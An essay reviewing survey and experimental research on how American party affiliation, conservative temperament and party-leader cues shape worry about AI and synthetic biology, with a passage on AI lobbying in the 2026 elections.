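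Republican politicians have concentrated on preventing laboratory accidents, while Democratic politicians have concentrated on public health and preparing for outbreaks. Both approaches would reduce the harm from an engineered virus. But a poll might find Republicans more concerned about pandemics if it asked about stopping risky experiments, and Democrats more concerned if it asked about funding vaccines.

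### Research limits and DNA screening

In May 2025, Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. The order also paused funding for such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy, but they missed its four-month deadline.

Paul has proposed a more permanent arrangement in his Risky Research Review Act, which would create an independent federal board with the power to block funding for high-risk life sciences research. Scientific societies, including the American Society for Microbiology, have warned that broad definitions of dangerous work could hold up ordinary research on infectious disease. Paul is one of the Senate's best-known critics of government regulation, so his bill shows that someone can be sceptical of regulation in general and still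 support it for a particular danger.

Laws on DNA orders have had support from both parties. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and some check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. In 2023, two Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, introduced a bill to make this screening compulsory. The following year, the Biden administration published rules that would require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen.

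Trump's 2025 order told officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed that deadline as well. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the suppliers themselves to screen.

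Politicians of both parties may find screening easier to support because it fits their existing concerns. Republicans can see it as a defence against terrorists and hostile states, and Democrats as a sensible rule for an industry that could otherwise cut corners. It also affects few voters directly, unlike school closures or mask requirements.

### Weapons made with the help of AI

Fear of biological weapons might link worry about AI to worry about synthetic biology, but pollsters rarely publish results on this danger by party. The closest evidence is the message experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which Trump voters ranked weapons of mass destruction higher among the dangers of AI than Democrats did.

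The experiment covered weapons of mass destruction in general, so some people may have been thinking of nuclear missiles. But the result fits the politics of biosecurity, where a deliberate attack by an enemy is a more familiar Republican concern than an accident at an American company. In Hart's 2013 survey, by contrast, worry about biological weapons was common among people otherwise optimistic about synthetic biology. If the same is true of AI, questions about whether the technology does more good than harm will fail to identify many people who worry about its use in weapons.

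### One worry or several?

Worry about synthetic biology includes several distinct attitudes. Moral objections to creating life are most common among religious people, who are numerous in both parties. Republicans have become more suspicious of virus laboratories, while Democrats have become more supportive of pandemic spending. Fear of biological weapons is widespread, and nobody has shown convincingly that it is more common in one party than the other.

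The evidence on synthetic biology mostly contradicts the simple prediction that Democrats would be more worried than Republicans about both AI and synthetic biology. Republicans were about as worried as Democrats about engineered fertiliser, less worried about food additives, and more inclined to believe that a laboratory had already caused a pandemic. The surveys found the expected large gap only on federal regulation, which concerns the remedy rather than how worried people are.

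The evidence is too old and patchy to rule out a party gap in 2026. Most of the surveys that asked about synthetic biology by name predate COVID-19. Some people who told Hart in 2013 that they had never heard of it have since lived through years of argument about virus laboratories. Republicans who once objected to artificial life on religious grounds may now think first of a possible lab leak in Wuhan.

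## Are conservatives by temperament more wary of new technology?

Some psychologists think conservatives are by temperament more cautious than liberals about anything new or threatening. If they are right, conservatives should worry more about AI, whatever they think of regulation or climate science, which is the opposite of the simple prediction. The theory fits the polls from before 2024, in which Republicans were usually warier than Democrats, but it cannot easily explain why Democrats now worry more. Conservatives trusted AI a little less than liberals in studies from around 2021, but the evidence that this reflects a lasting trait is much weaker.

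An influential version of the theory, *Political Conservatism as Motivated Social Cognition* (Jost, Glaser and colleagues, 2003), argues that conservatives resist change and accept inequality because both help them manage uncertainty and threat. If so, conservatives should find a powerful new technology especially unwelcome, because it brings change, uncertainty and possible danger.

### Conservatives trusted AI less before chatbots

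About a year before ChatGPT appeared, Castelo and Ward (2021) reported five online studies in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*. The studies covered particular uses of AI, such as driving cars, not systems with human-like abilities in every area.

In the first study, 400 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read a short text about the benefits of AI and two dangers: that it would put people out of work, and that it might become more intelligent than humans and start to manipulate or hurt them. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how risky it was to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. The table shows how much these ratings differed, in standard deviations, for each extra standard deviation of social conservatism among people of similar age, gender, education and income.

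| Use of AI | Comfort | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing disease | −0.13 | +0.14 |
| Driving cars | −0.19 | +0.22 |
| AI in general | −0.15 | +0.08 (not statistically significant) |

These effects are small. On its own, social conservatism accounted for 4% of the variation in comfort with driverless cars, 2% for AI in general and 1% for medical diagnosis.

Among people who saw the same amount of risk, conservatism no longer predicted comfort with AI for diagnosis or driving. Castelo and Ward suggest that conservatives are uncomfortable with AI because they see more risk in it. But people may call an idea risky because they already dislike it, and Castelo and Ward acknowledge that their figures also fit other explanations.

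The result for AI in general is the most relevant to worry about catastrophe. Participants had just read that AI might turn against humans, yet conservatives did not clearly rate it as riskier than liberals did. Castelo and Ward suspect that the phrase "AI in general" made people think partly of harmless uses such as music recommendations.

The researchers expected conservatives to be wary only where mistakes could do serious harm. In the second study, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from diagnosing disease to evaluating jokes. People who were more conservative trusted AI less with the serious tasks, but only by 0.04 standard deviations, and no less with the trivial ones. That tiny effect may be less certain than it looks, because the analysis seems to treat each person's 27 answers as coming from 27 different people.

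The third study found a larger difference. Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to consider AI that either drove a car or recommended music. Each extra standard deviation of conservatism was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more perceived risk for the car, but there was no detectable association for the music.

The last two studies tested moral reframing, which means arguing for something in terms of the audience's own moral values. In the fourth, 400 Americans read one of two arguments for using AI in healthcare. One appealed to purity, saying AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, and the other appealed to fairness, saying it would give people more equal access to care. Conservatives responded about equally to both. Liberals were less supportive after reading the purity argument, averaging 7.07 compared with 7.90 for the fairness argument. But only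 about 54 conservatives took part, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on them.

The fifth study was a better test because it recruited 200 conservatives. This time the conservative argument also appealed to patriotism and American tradition. Average support was 6.23 among people who read that argument and 6.26 among those who read about fairness and care. A deep-seated fear of AI would explain why the conservative argument did no better, but so would distrust of the university researchers behind the survey. Castelo and Ward suggest that trusted conservative sources might have more success.

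### A lasting trait cannot explain a quick reversal

The effects in the first study are large enough to account for much of the party gap at the time. If the average Republican was 1.5 standard deviations more conservative than the average Democrat, an effect of 0.15 would put the parties about 0.23 standard deviations apart. That is a gap of roughly 9 points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Pew found a 13-point party gap in concern about AI in 2023.

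But that gap had closed by 2025, and the temperaments of millions of people do not change in two years. Conservatives may still be warier by nature, but something else, such as party loyalty, may now outweigh their wariness. If so, temperament is a poor guide to which party will worry more.

Castelo and Ward also raise the possibility that conservatives distrusted the companies developing AI rather than the technology itself. They describe the main developers at the time as relatively liberal companies, such as Google and Facebook, that critics often accused of hostility to conservative views. By February 2026, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to have confidence in American AI companies, although the parties had been level two years earlier. This shift fits an explanation based on the companies better than one based on temperament, because a company's reputation can change much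 faster than a personality.

### Are conservatives more sensitive to threat?

The idea of a conservative temperament owes much of its fame to a laboratory study of 46 people in Lincoln, Nebraska, *Political Attitudes Vary with Physiological Traits* (2008). Oxley, Smith and colleagues recruited people with strong political views and showed them pictures, some of them threatening, such as a very large spider on a frightened person's face. Sensors measured changes in the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises when people sweat. The researchers also played sudden loud noises and measured how hard people blinked.

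Participants who reacted more strongly tended to support military spending, capital punishment and the Iraq War. Those who reacted less tended to support foreign aid and gun control. People have little control over how much they sweat, so the result suggested that political differences had biological roots.

The study had only 46 participants, however, so a correlation had to be about 0.29 or larger to be statistically significant. If the true link was weak, the study could have detected it only by overestimating its strength. In *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats* (2020), Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues repeated the study with 202 Americans, after registering their plan, and ran related tests on another 352 Americans and 81 people in the Netherlands. They did not find the original pattern.

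This failure does not contradict Castelo and Ward's surveys, in which people said how risky AI seemed to them. But Castelo and Ward cited other physiological research of this kind to argue that sensitivity to risk is central to how conservatives see the world. If the physiological evidence is unreliable, their surveys show only that conservatives at the time described some uses of AI as riskier.

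Some questionnaire evidence is more favourable to the theory. Fessler, Pisor and Holbrook (2017), in *Political Orientation Predicts Credulity Regarding Putative Hazards*, found that conservatives were more inclined than liberals to believe warnings about possible dangers. Samore, Fessler and colleagues (2018), in *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not*, found a similar pattern after Donald Trump's victory, which is evidence against the explanation that conservatives in the first study saw more danger because they were out of power.

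Still, conservatives do not believe every warning more readily. Republicans have been less worried than Democrats about both climate change and COVID-19. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2021) analyzed survey data on six types of threat from about 60,000 people in 56 countries and territories, and found that the association between threat and politics depends on the type of threat, the political domain, and the country.

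This makes it hard to predict attitudes to AI from sensitivity to threat. One person who calls AI dangerous may be thinking of mass unemployment, another of government surveillance and a third of a Chinese weapon. There is no reason to expect all three fears to be more common on the same side of politics.

### Do conservatives take fewer risks?

Willingness to take risks also varies with what people are risking. In *Political ideology, exploration of novel stimuli, and attitude formation* (Shook and Fazio, 2009), students played a computer game with unfamiliar beans. Some beans gained them points and others lost them points, and they could only learn which by trying them. Conservatives tried fewer beans, which looks like wariness of new things. But *Of deadly beans and risky stocks* (Fiagbenu, Proch and Kessler, 2021) compared the game with a version about company shares and found that the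 political difference depended on whether people were choosing beans or shares.

Workplace AI use is more direct evidence, since people wary of a new technology would presumably use it less. In a Gallup panel of workers, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they used AI frequently in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloom and Makridis's *The Politics of AI*.

This difference was no longer statistically significant among people with similar education, and it reversed when Bloom and Makridis also took account of occupation and industry. These results give no sign that Republicans avoid AI when it suits their work. But employers often decide which software their staff use, so a Republican who uses AI every day may still dislike it.

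### Values that party labels conceal

Two people with the same party and ideology can have very different values, so researchers may learn more by measuring values directly. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues measured the values of 3,524 American adults and 425 students, most of them technology workers, who were finishing a graduate course in AI in the spring of 2021.

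They measured four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and techno-scepticism. The scales for the first two came from research on cultural cognition. General risk aversion was a tendency to avoid risks in everyday life. Techno-scepticism was unease about new technology and distrust of the people who develop it, measured with statements such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies".

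The survey asked about AI in general and about six uses: predicting crime, automating jobs, diagnosing disease, driving cars, personalising news and products, and controlling weapons. Members of the public each answered questions about three of the six. Before each set of questions, they read about a benefit and a danger of that use.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several connected relationships at once. In the model, people's backgrounds and values affect how much they expect AI to benefit themselves and society. Backgrounds, values and expectations then all affect whether people support using AI, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it. The researchers assumed this order of effects, and other models could fit the data equally well.

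They also fitted a version in which the four values had no effect on any of these opinions. It kept background characteristics, including how liberal or conservative people were. The table shows how much of the variation in the public's answers each version explained.

| Opinion about AI | Without the four values | With the four values |
|---|---|---|
| I will benefit from it | 13% | 27% |
| Society will benefit from it | 11% | 26% |
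| It should be used | 46% | 47% |
| It should be carefully managed | 9% | 24% |
| The government should regulate it | 8% | 20% |

Adding values to the model more than doubled the variation it explained for four of the five opinions. Values explained little more about whether AI should be used, probably because the model already included whether people expected to benefit from its use.

Some of this improvement is circular. People who are uneasy about new technology in general will naturally be uneasy about AI, but that does not explain why either makes them uneasy. Mansell, Beyer and colleagues make the same criticism in *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence* of studies that use optimism about technology to explain support for AI.

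Individualists tended to support AI more, as they do other technologies. Egalitarians did too, although they are usually more sceptical of new technology. Since individualism is more common on the American right and egalitarianism on the left, each side has a value associated with support for AI. A party average can hide both influences. The average could also shift while people's values stayed the same, for instance if egalitarians came to see AI as a cause of inequality.

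People who were more averse to risk in general supported AI more. This fits poorly with the theory that conservatives dislike AI because they are cautious. The model may partly explain the result, because it compares people with equal techno-scepticism and so leaves out any caution that shows up as unease about technology. Cautious people might also have a good reason to like some uses of AI. For example, someone afraid of car crashes may prefer a computer to a tired human driver.

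Like Castelo and Ward, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that conservatives were less supportive of AI in general. But conservatives were more supportive of using it to predict crime and control weapons. The consequences of autonomous weapons could be among the most serious of any use of AI, so Castelo and Ward's theory implies that conservatives should be especially wary of them. Conservatives seem to have cared more about what the AI was for.

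Conservatives also expected less benefit from AI, yet they were less supportive of government regulation of it.

The technology students were much more favourable to AI than the public, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, but supported government regulation about as much. They were also more liberal, so an apparent difference in temperament between liberals and conservatives could instead reflect familiarity with computers. There were too few students to fit the full model to their answers, but simpler regressions suggested that the four values were mostly related to attitudes in the same direction as among the public.

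### Does the pattern hold in other countries?

If conservatives are naturally more wary of new technology, they should be so even in countries with different parties and leaders, but the evidence from abroad is inconsistent.

Evidence from Taiwan fits the theory. In *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, Wen and Chen surveyed 502 people in February 2020 and measured their ideology by their views on eight referendum issues, such as the death penalty and same-sex marriage. More liberal people saw less risk in AI, though they did not expect more benefit from it. Two of the three statements about risk were that AI would threaten human society and that it would challenge its continuity. These are closer to a fear of catastrophe than anything Castelo and Ward measured.

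However, the Taiwanese sample was unusual because everyone in it had already used some form of AI and 79% had a university degree. Wen and Chen concluded that ideology was a weaker predictor of opinions about AI than knowledge or science news.

They also describe a European study by Araujo and colleagues (2023), which asked about automated decisions in the media. Right-wing supporters tended to be more concerned about such decisions and more in favour of strict regulation. This again fits the theory, although a right-wing voter who distrusts the media may have been objecting to the media rather than the automation.

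Mansell and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a summer 2023 survey of about 5,400 residents of Toronto, Canada. People further to the right were slightly more supportive of AI (0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ideology) and slightly more likely to want its use encouraged (0.08).

As the theory predicts, right-leaning people scored lower on openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity about new things. But they were also more optimistic about AI, so being less open to new experiences does not necessarily make conservatives wary of it.

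In Toronto, voters for the left-wing New Democratic Party and the right-wing populist People's Party supported AI less than voters for the centre-left Liberals did. Mansell and colleagues suggest that populist voters on both sides may worry more about losing jobs to automation, but they did not test this, and their data include only 76 People's Party voters. Participants were volunteers, and about half had voted Liberal in 2021, so the survey may not represent even Toronto well.

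Lundgren and Tallberg's larger survey of seven countries found no detectable effect of left-right ideology on support for regulating AI. If conservatives and liberals differed strongly in temperament toward new technology, their support for regulation would probably have differed too.

Some of the North American evidence concerns jobs and prices. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, *Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and lose from AI. It then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who answer many questions in similar ways.

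*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four groups of people. "Complementers" expect AI to help workers do their jobs, and "substituters" expect it to replace them. "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the effects people predict, and "uncertains" have not made up their minds. These beliefs predicted how people voted and which policies they favoured. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt.

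Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs already divided voters along party lines, but this doesn't show that temperament was the cause. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, points out that parties have long-standing positions on unions, markets and the regulation of companies, which voters can apply to AI. Substituters were more likely to support restrictions on immigration, a mostly conservative cause in the United States, but they were also more likely to support taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI, which are more popular on the left.

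The survey dates from November 2023, when Republicans were still the warier party in the United States. Magistro and two colleagues plan to track these beliefs for two years. If the beliefs move from one party's supporters to the other's, temperament will be an even less likely explanation for them.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how people react to a warning about AI in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none at all.

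The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. If conservatives were more sensitive to threat, it should have affected them more. But Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences in the effects of the statements by political ideology, general risk aversion or country. They could have missed a small difference, and a warning about jobs is much milder than a warning about extinction. The effect on policy views had disappeared when the researchers surveyed some of the same people again a couple of months later.

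## Do party leaders decide which risks their supporters fear?

Temperament changes too slowly to explain why Republicans went from being more worried about AI than Democrats to less worried. Party leaders are a more plausible cause because they can change their position in a day. The history of COVID-19 and an experiment about the Zika virus both suggest that politics can divide people over a danger that is new to them. Republicans warmed to AI around the time Donald Trump won back the presidency, which fits this explanation. But Republican leaders disagree with each other about AI, and many of their voters disagree with Trump about regulation and data centres.

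### How party cues work

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters may use to form their own view. A voter who hears about a bill to license AI companies could read it, or she could oppose it because her senator does. Following the senator is quick, and it is reasonable if they usually agree.

Cues from party leaders should matter most on unfamiliar subjects, where people have no settled opinion and little experience to check the cue against. Renters can see for themselves whether their rent has gone up, but hardly anyone can check whether an AI system might escape human control. Still, a cue only works if it reaches people, and politicians rarely talk about most unfamiliar subjects.

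Agreement between leaders and supporters doesn't show that the supporters followed, because politicians read polls and often adopt what their voters already think. Voters who dislike a leader's position may also leave the party, which makes those who stay look more obedient than they are. Experiments avoid these problems because researchers randomly assign the party cues that participants receive.

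In two such experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on an imaginary free-trade agreement. People supported the agreement significantly less if they learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. They were also more likely to look for further information, so they were not simply following the cue without thinking.

Nobody appears to have published the same experiment with Trump's name, or a party's, attached to a warning about AI catastrophe. One of the closest studies, *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024), varied both the content of media messages and who delivered them. The messages were about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, so even a strong effect of the messenger would not show how people react to warnings of catastrophe.

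*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. They then asked whether the development of powerful AI should be paused immediately. Among 1,477 respondents who clearly preferred the Republican Party, 41% said yes. However, the experiment did not vary which party supported a pause.

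### The Zika experiment

The best evidence that political associations can change how worried people are comes from a study of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. In the spring of 2016, Americans had recently begun to hear about Zika, and their opinions about it did not yet vary with ideology or religion. In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) tested whether they could create such a division.

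Researchers randomly assigned 2,400 American adults to read one of three news stories. All three contained the same accurate health information about Zika, including official advice on sex and pregnancy. One story had a neutral headline about public health. Another opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread the virus, and the third opened with an anti-immigration group's warning that immigrants could spread it. Both political stories used the resentful language common in real campaigns on these subjects.

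Participants then rated how much risk Zika posed to the country and how concerned they were that it would reach their area. Kahan and colleagues combined the two answers into one measure of worry and compared people with different cultural values. The table shows average worry in standard deviations, where zero is the average for the whole sample.

| Story | Egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical individualists | Difference |
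|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Global warming | 0.25 | −0.49 | 0.75 |
| Immigration | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.21 |

(The difference for global warming is 0.75 rather than 0.74 because of rounding.)

With the global warming story, the gap between the groups grew because hierarchical individualists, who tend to doubt climate change, became less worried. Egalitarian communitarians did not become more worried. With the immigration story, hierarchical individualists became the more worried group.

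The gap was 0.30 larger with the global warming story than with the neutral one, but the margin of error was about 0.29, so chance could nearly explain the increase. The reversed gap in the immigration story is also barely distinguishable from zero. But the gap changed by almost a full standard deviation between the two political stories, which is far too much to be due to chance.

The political stories also affected what people believed. Participants were more likely to accept false statements about Zika when fearing it suited their cultural group, and this effect appeared mainly in people who knew more science. It made those who scored one standard deviation above average on a science test 27 percentage points more likely to say, wrongly, that Europe had an outbreak. For people with average scores, the difference was about 4 points.

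One of the false statements was that people infected with Zika always notice symptoms soon afterwards. People were more likely to believe this when fear of Zika suited their group, even though the statement makes Zika seem less dangerous than it is. Someone who believed it might skip precautions because they felt well.

The stories had no detectable effect on support for policies such as vaccine research and more money for disease control. Nearly everyone supported these policies already, which left little room for change. Still, the result shows that people's worry can shift while their policy views stay the same.

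The study is weaker evidence about politicians than about campaigners, because no party or leader appeared in the stories. It also measured people's reactions just after they had read a single article. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a made-up politician warned about AI and jobs, and the effect on policy views disappeared within a couple of months. The effects of real political messages may last longer because people hear them repeatedly from friends and the media.

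Kahan and colleagues think that repeated messages of this kind explain why Americans fought over the HPV vaccine but not the hepatitis B vaccine. Each protects against a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. Health agencies added the hepatitis B vaccine to the lists of shots that schools require, and most parents first heard of it from a doctor. The manufacturer of the HPV vaccine instead campaigned for state legislatures to make it compulsory, at first only for girls. Many parents therefore first heard of it from political news, where commentators argued about teenage sex and corporate greed.

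The vaccines make a good comparison because the diseases they prevent are so similar. But the HPV vaccine was new, and its maker had sought approval only for girls, so it might have caused a dispute even without the campaign in the legislatures.

### COVID-19 divided the parties within weeks

The first confirmed American case of COVID-19 was in January 2020. About eight weeks later, in mid-March, Pew found that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans considered the outbreak a major threat to the health of the US population, a gap of 26 points. By July, the figures were 85% and 46%, a gap of 39 points.

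Party cues are an obvious explanation. Trump said in February that the coronavirus was under control, while leading Democrats accused him of not taking it seriously. Republicans had no long-standing position on coronaviruses to draw on, and some conservatives had been among the first to warn about the virus. Senator Tom Cotton, for example, called for limits on travel from China in January.

Geography probably explains some of the early gap between Democrats' and Republicans' worry about COVID-19. The first large American outbreaks were in and around cities such as Seattle and New York, where most people vote Democratic, so Democrats had more immediate reason to worry. But by July 2020 the virus was spreading quickly in Texas, Florida and Arizona, and the gap was wider than in March.

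The share of Republicans who saw a major threat rose by 13 points as the epidemic grew. Cues from party leaders seem to have affected how strongly people reacted to the danger rather than whether they reacted.

Supporters of the president's party may also worry less because they trust the government to cope, whatever their leaders say about the danger. In 2014, when Barack Obama was president, Republicans worried more than Democrats about Ebola. The trust explanation and the cue explanation both predict that Republicans would worry less about COVID-19 under Trump, so partisan differences during the pandemic don't favor either one, and the same problem arises with AI.

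### Both parties' leaders disagree about AI

Trump has given Republicans several cues on AI. He opposes slowing its development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. On September 29, 2026, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord can't be enforced in court. By signing it, they accepted that the companies need some oversight, but the companies remain largely in charge of it.

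Other prominent people on the right want much stricter limits. Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Trump's first term, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, joined a Democrat in proposing mandatory federal testing of the most advanced AI systems.

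Trump mostly talks about the remedy, arguing that the drawbacks of slowing down are too great. A loyal Republican could accept this and still be frightened of AI. Bannon and Hawley talk about the hazard as well, warning that AI is dangerous. Republicans therefore hear conflicting messages from the right about whether to slow down, but no equally strong message that AI is harmless.

Democrats also disagree, though more about how to treat the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called in December 2025 for a pause on building data centres. In 2024, Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Jimmy Panetta, a Democratic congressman from California, stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", according to NDTV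 Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

### Votes in Congress and the states

In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to put a ten-year limit on states' power to regulate AI. Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation* describes the plan as part of that year's budget bill. The House passed its version of the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known about the limit and would have voted against the bill if she had.

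On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the limit. The margin partly reflects tactics rather than agreement. Senator Ted Cruz, the plan's main supporter, voted to remove the limit after a compromise collapsed. Some senators mainly wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or musicians' voices. Still, the vote shows that few Republican senators felt they had to defend the plan, even though the White House had supported it.

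Republican leaders then tried again and failed, and Trump issued an executive order instead, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. In the December 2025 order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By May 2026, the White House was preparing a federal law that would favour the industry, and Democrats already opposed it.

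State politicians first dealt with AI when neither party had a clear position on it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for regulation in both parties, even for some kinds that one might expect to be controversial. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI, but the debates over actual laws also suggested broad support in both parties.

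Jacobson and colleagues argue that AI did not belong to any one area of policy, so legislators could choose an area where the parties weren't already fighting. They call this "subsystem shopping". For example, a legislator worried about biased algorithms could introduce a bill on insurance pricing instead of one on racial justice. Supporters of AI bills also brought in academics whom both parties trusted, and chose flexible rules.

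This became harder as lobbyists organised and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. Jacobson and colleagues cite research suggesting that state legislators' party and ideology increasingly shape AI policy, with partisan divides over consumer protection. But party control of the state government doesn't seem to explain which states pass AI laws. Texas and Utah, both run by Republicans, have passed their own.

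Republican local officials also moved towards majority support for regulation between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though they still favoured it less than Democrats did. They can't have been following Trump, who took the opposite position only later. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a more likely cause.

### Did Republican voters follow Trump?

Some of the best evidence on timing comes from *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measures American opinion daily. Starting in December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidency and his party won both houses of Congress, Republicans on average supported developing AI more than Democrats did. The parties' trends differed by more than chance would explain.

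The project's author suggests that people may support powerful new technologies more when their own party is in power. Even without a cue about AI, a Republican might feel safer simply because she trusted the people who would soon control the government. The change began before Trump took office, so his later decisions on AI cannot have caused the first part of it, though his campaign or his alliance with technology executives could have.

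Republicans and Democrats have also grown further apart in how they rate individual AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans.

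This is a real change in how the parties see the companies, but it isn't evidence that Trump caused the change. The gap could have grown because Republicans came to like OpenAI, Democrats came to dislike it, or both. Democrats didn't need a cue from their leaders to notice technology executives standing beside Trump or donating to his party. A company's reputation is also a poor measure of fear, because a person can admire OpenAI's products and still worry about what they will lead to.

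Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, fits the cue explanation poorly. Its scores among Republicans and Democrats were only 1 point apart, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans took their view of AI companies from Trump, they should have turned against Anthropic, and Democrats should have warmed to it. Perhaps too few people had heard about the dispute for it to affect the scores.

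Trump has had trouble persuading even his own voters on regulation. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in May that Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris's voters, but still doubted that the industry should develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that most Republican voters did not accept that no regulation was best.

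The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* goes further and says that Trump voters in Republican states would oppose Republican candidates who want to speed up AI with few limits. People in the survey agreed more with statements by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI. The institute has campaigned against overriding state AI laws, although it says it tried to word its questions neutrally. The statements also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't show how much the speaker mattered. And people often tell pollsters that one issue would change their vote, then vote for their usual party.

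Data centres are a harder test of Trump's influence because he has openly backed them. Before the 2026 elections, he said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data centre. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 52% of Republicans nonetheless opposed building data centres in their community, as did 76% of Democrats, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

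Local data centres are also the issue on which a party leader's cue should have the least effect. People can hear the noise and read their electricity bills, so they depend less on what politicians tell them. Loss of control over AI is much harder to judge from experience. Trump could therefore have little influence on how Republicans see a local data centre but much more on how seriously they take a warning about superintelligence.

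Some leaders followed the voters on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the centre of AI development, but Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that he later said Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. In Florida, a group that opposes strict AI rules spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor, who then endorsed state regulation. Anyone who compared the positions of politicians and voters only at the end of 2026 could easily mistake these for cases of voters following their leaders.

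### AI in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI in the 2026 elections, and neither belonged to a single party. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the donations to the related group Public First Action came from Anthropic.

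A former Democratic congressman and a former Republican congressman lead Public First. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future also has one leader from Democratic politics and one from Republican politics. Both networks supported candidates from both parties.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was inside the Democratic Party. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. In North Carolina, Public First helped a sitting Democrat, Valerie Foushee, beat a more left-wing challenger. Support for AI rules did not always come from the left of the party.

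The networks' success rates are weak evidence of what voters wanted. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Both groups also worked mostly in primaries. An Intercept analysis published days before the election, cited by HR NEWS, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

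Individual donors were more partisan. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Many Democrats campaigned against technology billionaires and data centres, and their party won control of Congress. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his campaign and beat a Republican senator. Gina Hinojosa did the same in Texas and beat Abbott.

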